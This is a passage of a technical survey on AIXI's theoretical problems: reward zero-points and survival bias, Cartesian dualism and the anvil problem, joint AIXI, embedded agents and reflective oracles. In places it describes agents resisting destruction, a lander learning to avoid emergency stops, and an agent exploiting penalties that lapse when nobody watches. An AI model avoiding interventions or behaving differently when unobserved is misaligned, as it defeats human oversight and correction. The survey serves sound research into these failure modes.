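Such a shift is normally harmless. Leike and Hutter note that if an environment has no missing probability, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers the value of every policy by $c$. With missing probability, however, a policy loses $c$ only at the steps that it survives to see:

$$V^\pi_{\text{shifted}} = V^\pi - c\,S^\pi.$$

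Here $S^\pi$ is the expected share of the discounted future in which percepts still arrive. Policies that keep the agent alive longer have a larger $S^\pi$, so the shift lowers their value more.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment makes this easy to calculate. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weight of step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so that policy is worth

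$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac23.$$

The agent takes the safe action, even though the risky one pays twice as much.

The safe policy has $S = 1$ and the risky one has $S = \frac13$. If the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth $1 - 3 = -2$ and the risky one $\frac23 - 1 = -\frac13$, so the agent now takes the risk. This can happen even if both rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, and the risky policy is worth about 0.47, against 0.4 for the safe one. The preference switches when the subtracted constant $c$ is $\frac12$.

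Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, without its designers having to specify a trigger. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

The proposal also assumes that the agent's percepts end exactly when its hardware is destroyed. But some programs in the mixture may represent destruction as an endless series of blank observations, each with a reward of $-1$. If these programs have enough weight, the agent will treat destruction as the worst outcome and resist it.

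### Survival as evidence

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which includes only survival. Martin and colleagues pair each risky environment with a safe twin, which gives the possible percepts the same relative probabilities but never ends. Each time the agent survives a risk, Bayes' rule shifts probability from the risky environment to the twin. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment over the twin, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

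The safe twin of the perilous environment always pays 2 for action 2. Suppose an agent gives the perilous environment a weight of $p$ and the twin the rest. Always taking action 2 is then worth $\frac23p + 2(1-p)$, which is more than 1 if $p$ is below 3/4. An agent that starts at $p = 0.7$ therefore takes the risk. If it is really in the perilous environment and survives, $p$ falls to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.5}{0.7\times 0.5 + 0.3} \approx 0.54,$$

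and a second survival brings it down to 0.37. After ten survivals, the agent estimates its risk at about 0.1% per step, when it is actually 50%. Only one agent in 1,024 gets that far.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death along its actual history tends to zero, whether the true environment is safe or risky. This limit applies only if the agent survives forever, which no agent does at a constant risk of 50% per step. More generally, an agent has a positive chance of surviving forever only on histories where the risks add up to a finite total, and there the true risk also tends to zero. The finite calculation is more informative because it shows how badly surviving agents can underestimate a risk that persists.

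The theorem also requires the safe twin to be in the agent's class. If the true environment is computable, the twin is too, so AIXI's class contains it. The twin can fall outside the class if programs can only approximate the true environment from below. Solomonoff's prior is an example, since Leike and Hutter prove that its rescaled version cannot be approximated from below.

The estimate falls only for risks the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay put or jump off a cliff and die. It never jumps, so the risky environment and its twin predict the same percepts and keep their relative weights. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

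### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximize functions of its history other than the sum of rewards, so they had to decide how much a history is worth if it breaks off. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and in a note introducing the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified. A program may stop for reasons unrelated to danger to the agent.

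Wyeth and Hutter instead treat a program that stops as one that has failed to make a prediction. The missing probability might then belong to any continuation of the history. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which covers every way of assigning the missing probability. They evaluate each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For a semimeasure of this kind, the result equals the Choquet integral, which generalizes the ordinary average to probabilities that are not additive.

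If rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so valuing missing probability at the worst continuation gives the same result as reading it as death. Standard AIXI's avoidance of missing probability is therefore compatible with either reading. But the only rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so its worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy then has value $\frac13\times 2 + \frac23\times 1 = \frac43$, and the agent prefers it.

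| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with zero reward forever | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling, so that the reward of 2 always arrives | 1 | 2 |

Under the worst-case rule, shifting the rewards does not change the agent's choices, provided the worst possible reward shifts with them. If rewards range from $-1$ to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of $-1$ per step, so an agent that is certain to get no further predictions after an action has no reason to seek that outcome.

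The two readings also differ in computability. Under the worst-case rule, an approximation can treat everything a program has not printed yet as the worst case. Each new percept can then only raise the estimate, so for suitable utility functions an algorithm can approach the value from below. Under the death reading with negative rewards, a missing percept counts as 0, which is higher than the reward of any percept that might still arrive. New percepts therefore lower the estimate, and in general an algorithm cannot approach the value from below.

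Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. They suggest that a philosophically justified way of rescaling might be better.

### The same behaviour with an explicit terminal state

Martin and colleagues caution that their agents are incomputable and that computable ones may behave differently. One can check whether they do by giving the perilous environment two explicit states, running and ended, with a reward of 0 in the ended state. This model has no missing probability, and a person can calculate every value in it.

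By the equivalence theorem, the safe and risky policies are still worth 1 and 2/3, or $-2$ and $-\frac13$ after the designer subtracts 3 from the rewards in the running state. An agent willing to accept a shortfall of 0.1 would make the same choices, because the gaps between these values are larger than that. The agent's estimate of risk still falls each time it survives, since that calculation required only two hypotheses. These behaviours come from reward maximization, the zero point of the reward scale and Bayes' rule, and don't require Solomonoff induction.

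The designer can now choose the terminal reward. If it drops to $-3$ when the other rewards drop, the risky policy is worth $\frac23 - 3 = -\frac73$, less than the safe policy's $-2$, so the agent chooses the safe policy again. The designer can also leave terminal states out of the model, which is impossible with AIXI's class because no algorithm can tell which programs will stop.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem with the zero point. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested for it in *DERAIL* with a pair of three-state tasks in which an agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is $+1$ in one task and $-1$ in the other, so ending early is the best choice only in the second. They trained several versions of an algorithm that learns by imitating demonstrations. Two versions prolonged the episode even in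 the $-1$ task, and a third ended it early even in the $+1$ task.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trace such biases to the zero reward that these algorithms implicitly assign after an episode ends. In one experiment, they gave a simulated hopping robot the same positive reward at every step and no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolonged the episode. They propose having the algorithm learn a reward for the terminal state too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that this may not work if an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

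The implicit zero can also affect how a system responds to human intervention. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a simulated lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops at the expense of its task. The stops carried no penalty, but the lander learned to avoid them because the training algorithm counted the value after a stop as zero.

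## Cartesian dualism: an agent modelled as separate from its environment

AIXI's policy is a fixed function from histories to actions, and its environment is a program that reads the actions and prints percepts. The program may stop printing percepts, but it cannot read, damage or rewrite the policy. Researchers call this separation Cartesian dualism, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances.

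*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a dualistic agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and controls only the buttons. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

The dualist assumption enters the AIXI equation through its nested maximizations. Each $\max$ represents a later choice by the same agent, with its memory intact and unlimited computing power. Damage to the agent can therefore affect its plan only by changing later percepts.

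Suppose a screen shows at each step which of two buttons will give a reward of 1. The agent can also get a one-time reward of 5 by scrambling its circuits, after which it will press buttons at random. With $N$ steps left, scrambling is actually worth $5 + N/2$ on average and declining is worth $N$, so the agent should decline if $N$ is more than 10. A planner that assumes it will keep choosing well values scrambling at $5 + N$, so it always accepts.

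### The anvil

The best-known example of this error is an agent that drops an anvil on the computer running it. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth's defence of the model, summarizes the argument: AIXI gives zero probability to being part of its environment, so a direct approximation of it would be willing to do this.

Bensinger (2014) makes the case at length in *The Problem with AIXI*, drawing on Yudkowsky's arguments. In Bensinger's view, AIXI's hypotheses concern only the possible causes of its percepts, so they cannot directly describe a world without AIXI. A hypothesis under which the percepts end also takes extra bits to specify, and AIXI has never experienced anything that would support it.

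This overstates the limits on what AIXI can represent. Its hypothesis class includes programs that stop printing, as Wyeth points out in a comment on the post, and programs that print blank screens with zero reward forever. Either kind describes what the anvil would do to AIXI's rewards. The remaining dispute is over how much weight AIXI gives these programs before the anvil falls.

The weights matter because AIXI does not experiment for its own sake. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.7 per step from its work. It assigns probability $p$ to dropping the anvil reducing this to 0 forever, probability $q$ to it raising the reward to 1 forever, and the remaining probability to it changing nothing. Dropping the anvil then increases expected reward only if $0.3q > 0.7p$, so an agent that considers the two changes equally likely won't drop it. But if both have a probability of one in a million and the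 agent has 1,000 steps left, the expected loss is less than a thousandth of a point, and a tiny reward for dropping the anvil would be enough to make the agent do it.

One commenter on Bensinger's post argued that a program that predicts AIXI's experiences will survive the computer's destruction needs extra bits to treat the computer as a special piece of the universe. Another replied that every program that predicts AIXI's percepts must already single out that piece, since it has to read the percepts from somewhere. Such a program might report the electric field at certain points in space, and those points still exist after the anvil has fallen. Programs that differ only in what they print afterwards fit AIXI's past equally well, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths, which vary with the choice of universal machine.

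### Whether training would help

Bensinger's post is a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, who first suggests a sensor that reports the state of AIXI's transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would still assume that its future actions will follow from its memories in the usual way.

The defender then proposes training AIXI to be careful. For example, its operators could reduce its reward slightly as it nears a cliff. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI which dangers its operators recognize, and that a small penalty may not outweigh the chance of a large reward at the bottom. AIXI would also learn that the penalties stop when nobody is near the button.

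Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's posts. One rejected the idea that AIXI needs to be in its own hypothesis class, arguing that to behave usefully it only has to learn how its percepts depend on its actions. On this view, if someone rewires the robot so that one action has the effect of another, the result is a different computable environment, which AIXI's class already contains. The researcher added that any learner, including a human, may not know that an anvil is dangerous before it has relevant experience.

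In the button example, the matching environment replaces the agent's choice with a random press after the scrambling. A planner certain of this environment correctly values the act at $5 + N/2$. It still models its choices as sound and the world as garbling them, but this doesn't change the decision.

Bensinger replied to this kind of objection by distinguishing a lack of data from a faulty prior. A newborn may hurt itself because it has never seen an accident, but an adult who has seen other people die concludes that the same could happen to them. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot draw this conclusion from any amount of data, because it has no hypothesis under which it is one of the agents it observes. If it saw an identical AIXI destroyed, it would learn nothing about itself.

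Another commenter's example weakens this argument. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different cities that share their data. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI loses its sensors and motors in that city. It could learn from this that destroying the last machine would leave it with no way to earn reward, without ever identifying itself with the machines. The exchange was informal and neither side offered a proof. It does establish that AIXI's hypothesis class contains suitable hypotheses, but whether they would gain enough weight in time depends on the prior and on how much damage the agent's early accidents do.

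It also depends on what AIXI records. Suppose a mild, reversible knock makes the agent press random buttons for a while. If its history contains the buttons it actually pressed, every right press earned 1 and every wrong press earned 0, as they would without interference, so the agent learns nothing about the knock. Wyeth's remedy is for AIXI to ignore this record and work out which buttons it would have chosen. The first time it would have chosen correctly but received a reward of 0, AIXI rules out the hypothesis of no interference.

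*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* argues that an agent of this kind could learn that the outside world affects how reliably its body carries out its actions, and might therefore succeed as a physical machine. To learn this, it would still need to have some reversible accidents before a fatal one. If it gets more computing power and recalculates its earlier choices, it may also mistake its old errors for outside interference.

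### When the computation itself matters

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for situations where no amount of training would help. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a robot controlled by AIXItl has the chance to trade goods worth \$1 for goods worth \$100. Its partner agrees only if it reads a fixed part of the robot's memory and finds a short program there that is certain to hand over the goods. AIXItl chooses the robot's outputs but cannot replace its own program, so it never gets the trade.

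*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which the heat from an agent's computation affects its reward, without anyone reading its code. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one, worth 1. An agent that cracks the box open can take all ten, but doing so requires a very large amount of computation. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A small program that always takes one prize earns 1. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so it overheats and earns 0 even if it decides to take only one prize.

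The reward here depends on both the action and how the agent arrived at it. No environment in Hutter's framework can express this for all agents, because an environment receives only actions. An environment can express it for AIXItl alone, since every action AIXItl takes earns 0. AIXItl could learn this and predict its rewards perfectly, but it still fails because its available actions don't include thinking less.

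A designer could add an action that switches the planner off for a few steps, which would solve this particular game. Letting the agent rewrite its whole program is riskier. A reply to *Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out that such an agent would probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of what its changes would do. The reply adds that every agent without detailed prior information has this problem, not only variants of AIXI.

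*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* objects that such situations almost never arise in practice, and that nobody could read AIXI's code because no program implements it. The second objection does not apply to AIXItl, which is a program. How often the situations arise is an empirical question, but a robot with a limited battery faces a mild version of the heating problem whenever planning uses power it needs to move.

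### Two separate claims

Critics of AIXI often combine two claims. One is that AIXI cannot model itself because it is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. The other is that AIXI is modelled as if physical events could not affect its policy. These claims are independent, since an agent could have a perfect model of an identical twin and still plan as if nothing could damage its own decision-making.

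The claim about computation also holds for computable predictors. Soares considers a predictor limited to programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of these programs, which takes far more than $t$ steps. Any world that contains the predictor must carry out all of these steps each turn, so no program in the class can fully simulate that world. As Soares puts it, the predictor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising the limits doesn't help, because the predictor's own computation grows with them. A planner with only two models has the same problem if each uses the full $t$ steps.

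The obstacle therefore affects any planner that runs complete simulations of every candidate world, but it doesn't rule out partial models. An agent needs much less computation to know that it is fragile than to predict its own next decision. For example, the rule that a computer stops working when something heavy lands on it is short and fast to run, so a small class can contain it. A model can also treat a calculation that is too long to run as a source of random noise.

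The true environment can belong to AIXI's hypothesis class even though AIXI is incomputable, because the environment only has to specify how percepts depend on actions. This relation may be computable even if the process that chooses the actions is not. Realizability fails if the percepts carry traces of AIXI's own computation, such as its heat, or if the world contains another AIXI. The next section covers the case of several such agents.

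Soares's more ambitious aim is a theory of learning for an agent that is computed by the world it is learning about. He says such a theory needs a set of possible worlds, a way to score the agent's predictions in each, and a prior over the worlds. All three are hard to specify. For example, most computable worlds do not contain the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. An agent inside its world can also improve its score by making the world easier to predict.

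Standard reinforcement learning, like AIXI, treats the policy as exempt from physics. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that the agent in this framework is external to its environment and immortal, and that its resources do not depend on those of the environment. Even a program with a small model that learns to steer a vacuum cleaner rests on this assumption.

In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth defends AIXI by conceding that it is a dualist but arguing that every other major approach to machine learning is too. He expects small patches to be enough. He argues that most people believed in a separate soul for thousands of years and still survived, probably with the help of pain, and that a designer could likewise give AIXI a negative reward for bumps and overheating.

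The comparison shows that AIXI is not unusually flawed, but it also means that agents people can build share the flaw. Pain is a patch of the kind Bensinger criticizes, since it protects an agent only from dangers that evolution or the designer has already met. Pain would have helped in the button example if the scrambling had caused more than 5 points of it.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

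Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as part of its environment and found none, according to the announcement of *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In this paper, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to make AIXI less dualistic. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so each hypothesis has to explain the actions as well as the percepts. The agent still picks the actions that maximize expected reward.

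The change affects how the agent weighs its hypotheses. After a history $h$ and a possible next action $a$, hypothesis $\nu_i$ has weight

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)},$$

where $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to all the actions and percepts so far, including $a$. An action therefore counts as evidence about the world. Suppose that under one hypothesis the agent usually presses a button, with probability 0.9, and the button pays with probability 0.8. Under another, the agent rarely presses it, with probability 0.1, and it pays with probability 0.2. If the two start with equal weight, AIXI expects the button to pay half the time. Joint AIXI reasons that if it presses the button, it is probably in the world where it usually does. The first hypothesis then has a weight of 0.9, and the expected payment is $0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 0.74$.

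Wyeth and Hutter test the agent's learning in one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept copies the preceding action. AIXI's mixture always assigns the correct percepts a probability at least as large as this environment's prior weight, whatever the actions are. The joint mixture has no such lower bound, because a hypothesis can lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

A class of two hypotheses shows how this happens. The first correctly predicts that each percept copies the action but treats the actions as coin flips, so it assigns each correct pair of action and percept a probability of 0.5. The second predicts each action with probability 0.9 but gives the matching percept a probability of only 0.9, so it assigns the pair a probability of 0.81. After ten rounds, the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 124, although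 the second is worse at predicting percepts.

It is harder to make the universal mixture predict badly, since it also contains hypotheses that predict both computable actions and the copying well. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability of the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The joint mixture's probability for the whole series of correct percepts tends to zero.

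The agent recovers if it rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop.

Both theorems apply to the copying environment. Rescaling can push the correct percept's probability to 1 only if the wrong percept's share is already vanishing, so the shortfall must consist almost entirely of missing probability. For example, if the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, then 0.399 is missing, and rescaling raises the 0.6 to about 0.998. Joint AIXI therefore does not come to expect the wrong percept. If missing probability is read as death, it keeps suspecting that it is about to die. This failure depends on the incomputable mixture, because it needs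 programs that may stop and that no algorithm can filter out. The failure with two hypotheses involves no missing probability. It depends on realizability, since neither hypothesis describes both the actions and the percepts correctly.

Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that turns each joint hypothesis into an ordinary environment and updates only on how well each one predicts percepts. The resulting mixture gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so the lower bound holds again.

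Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce the sequence that the adversary needs, so the failure might not arise in practice. It is also not known whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The recovery theorem does not establish how fast the agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter think the theorem is unlikely to extend to environments with random percepts, but this is an open problem. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is also uncertain about its own policy but assumes that the policy and the environment are independent. Reflective AIXI uses an oracle that brings the agent into its own class.

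Even if joint AIXI learned perfectly, it would be only partly embedded. Its actions are events in the world under its hypotheses, but the maximization that selects them still takes place outside that world, where nothing in the world can damage it.

### Agents that their environment computes

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two stages. In the first, they store the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the current policy proposes a successor, and the environment returns the policy that will run next, which may differ from the proposed one. An outside device with unlimited computing power still does the agent's computation.

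Letting the environment read the agent's code is enough to ensure that every agent fails in some environment. For any program, there is an environment that gives zero reward to agents running that program and full reward to all others. Such an environment can give different rewards to two agents that behave identically, whereas the other environments that defeat AIXI can reduce its reward only in response to its actions.

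In the second stage, the environment also does the thinking. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state and $u$ is the utility function. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits with the highest value.

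The AIXI equation has a maximization at every step, whereas this one has none. The only choice is the programmers' choice of $\pi_1$, made before the agent starts running. Everything after that, including the agent's decisions, is part of what the world does under $\rho$. The world limits the agent's time and memory, and can destroy the agent.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent starts as a small block of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. If gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 10% per step, it lasts 10 steps on average. If a shield lowers that probability to 1%, the heart lasts 100 steps on average, so the programmers should choose the shield. The agent need not contain any representation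 of the goal.

The anvil poses no special difficulty here, because $\rho$ describes what anvils do to computers, and a program that drops one on itself therefore gets a low value. The heating problem also disappears, because the world determines how hot each program gets. If $\rho$ is computable and loses no probability, a program could in principle evaluate all the candidates to any precision, so the definition doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction either.

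But the equation assumes that the programmers already have $\rho$. Soares objects that a distribution already capturing our beliefs about the world explains little about how an agent inside that world should learn. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

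The model also doesn't specify how a successful program would reason about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid the question by scoring each program only on its results. In work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Soares study an agent in this framework that uses formal logic to reason about its future versions. Under one naive approach, the agent can put off an important task forever because each day it concludes that a later version of itself will do the task.

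## Reflective oracles and agents that can predict each other

If two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. Each therefore faces an incomputable environment outside its hypothesis class, and on-policy convergence no longer guarantees that it will learn the consequences of its actions. Game theorists found the same problem with much simpler players.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat one game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about how the others will play, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if the beliefs meet this condition, the players learn to predict how the game will be played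 and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the class other players are using. If the class lacks those replies, players who learn well will act in ways that their opponents have ruled out.

### Why best replies leave the class

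In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Suppose each believes the other shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability, and considers all values of that probability equally likely. Each then predicts with Laplace's rule of succession and shows whichever side is more likely to win.

If both show heads when the odds are even, the matcher's first seven coins are H, H, H, T, T, T, T and the mismatcher's are H, T, T, T, T, T, H. In the fourth round, the mismatcher gives heads a probability of 4/5, but the matcher is certain to show tails. Each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin, but both follow fixed rules, so neither strategy is in the class. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses this kind of belief to illustrate the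 problem.

Adding the missing strategies to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a larger class changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best replies, and the new replies may again be missing. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning it already contains the best replies to the beliefs it produces.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then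 on. If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best reply may fall outside the class.

### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, lists them:

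- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- The class always contains an approximately best reply.

The result applies to games like matching pennies, where no action is best against every opponent move and moving first, in full view of the opponent, is worse than moving second.

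Foster and Young's theorem places no restriction on the players' beliefs. It assumes that each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, and that players know only their own payoffs. In matching pennies, players can predict each other well only if they randomize, because an opponent who foresaw a choice would exploit it. But an exact maximizer randomizes only between actions with exactly equal expected payoffs.

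If a player forecasts heads with probability 0.127, that player is indifferent between actions only if their four payoffs satisfy one exact equation. Only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of rounds, so randomly drawn payoffs have zero probability of satisfying any of these equations. This argument covers players who care only about the present round. Foster and Young extend the result to patient players and conclude that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

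The theorem depends on exact maximization, not on incomputability. Suppose the stakes are 1 and $-1$, and the random amounts lie within 0.01 of zero. If both players toss fair coins and expect each other to do so, their forecasts are exactly right, and each gives up at most 0.01 per round. So players who accept that shortfall can predict each other from the start.

### An oracle that may answer at random

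Two programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. A halting oracle, which reports whether an ordinary program stops, does not solve this problem because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduce an oracle that programs can ask about one another. A query is a pair $(M,p)$ and means roughly "Does program $M$ print 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program $M$ may toss coins and consult the same oracle $O$. The oracle may also randomize, independently at each call. It is reflective if, for every program $M$ and every rational $p$ between 0 and 1,

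$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 1) > p \;\implies\; O(M,p)=1 \text{ with certainty},$$

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O = 0) > 1-p \;\implies\; O(M,p)=0 \text{ with certainty}.$$

Here $M^O$ is the output of $M$ when it runs with the oracle $O$. If $M$ always prints 0 or 1, the oracle can answer either way only when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$. If $M$ may run forever, the oracle can answer either way for a range of $p$. For example, suppose $M$ prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise prints nothing. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.3 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.5, but it may give either answer for $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

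A program $L$ can query the oracle about $(L, \frac12)$ and print the opposite of the answer, because a standard construction lets a program contain its own code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $L$ prints 1 with probability $1-q$.

If $q$ were below 1/2, $L$ would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making $q = 1$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, making $q = 0$. Both cases are contradictory, so $q = \frac12$. $L$ then prints 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows the oracle to answer at random. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same argument gives $q = 0.7$.

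The program can contradict every answer without making the oracle's probabilities wrong, because the program receives only a random answer, not the probability $q$ itself.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof involves finding consistent probabilities for all programs and queries at once. It first assigns each program $M$ a number $v(M)$, intended as the probability that $M$ prints 1, and each query a number $q(M,p)$, intended as the probability that the oracle answers 1. It then revises both sets of numbers.

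The revised $q(M,p)$ is 1 if $v(M) > p$, 0 if $v(M) < p$, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised $v(M)$ follows from the program's next step. If $M$ stops after printing 1, it is 1. If $M$ tosses a coin, it is the weighted average of the values for the two ways the program can continue. If $M$ consults the oracle about $(N,p)$, it is

$$q(N,p)\,v(M_1) + \big(1-q(N,p)\big)\,v(M_0),$$

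where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the states of $M$ after the answers 1 and 0.

A pair of lists that can remain unchanged under revision gives a reflective oracle. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that the possible lists form a compact convex set, that the allowed revisions of any list form a non-empty, closed and convex set, and that limits of allowed revisions are also allowed.

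For the contrary program, the graph of the revised answer probability against the current one is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. Without a free choice at 1/2, the graph would jump over the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. The free choice fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

### What the oracle can and cannot compute

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities. If one could, another program $C$ could use it to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle $O$ answers 1 to $(C,\frac12)$, and then print 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. $C$ neither tosses coins nor calls the oracle, so its output is fixed, and $O$ must predict it with certainty. But $C$ prints the opposite of whatever $O$ predicts, which is a contradiction.

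Leike and colleagues prove that no query can decide whether a program halts for every reflective oracle. For example, let $H_n$ run program $n$ and print 1 if $n$ halts. If $n$ halts, the oracle must answer 1 to $(H_n,\frac12)$. If $n$ runs forever, $H_n$ prints nothing and the oracle may answer either way, so an answer of 1 does not show that $n$ halts. If the oracle is limit-computable, a method for deciding halting would let a program calculate the oracle's probabilities and then contradict them, as $C$ does.

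Some reflective oracles reveal which programs halt, because their answers about programs that never print are unconstrained and can encode any pattern. These oracles are not limit computable.

The fixed-point proof does not show how to construct an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that converges to one. At stage $k$, it assigns probabilities to the first $k$ queries, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps. Each stage has finitely many assignments to try, and if no refinement of the current assignment passes the check, the procedure backtracks.

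At least one chain of refinements never fails, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every check. The procedure can revise each stage only a finite number of times, so its assignments eventually settle and converge to a reflective oracle. As with approximations of AIXI, nobody can tell when the current answers are close to the final ones.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

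An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let $V(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the program $E$ print 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(1)-V(0)+1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on $(E,\frac12)$ and takes the action it returns. If the actions tie, the oracle may return either one, possibly at random. This removes the difficulty with ties that keeps some exactly optimal policies from being limit computable.

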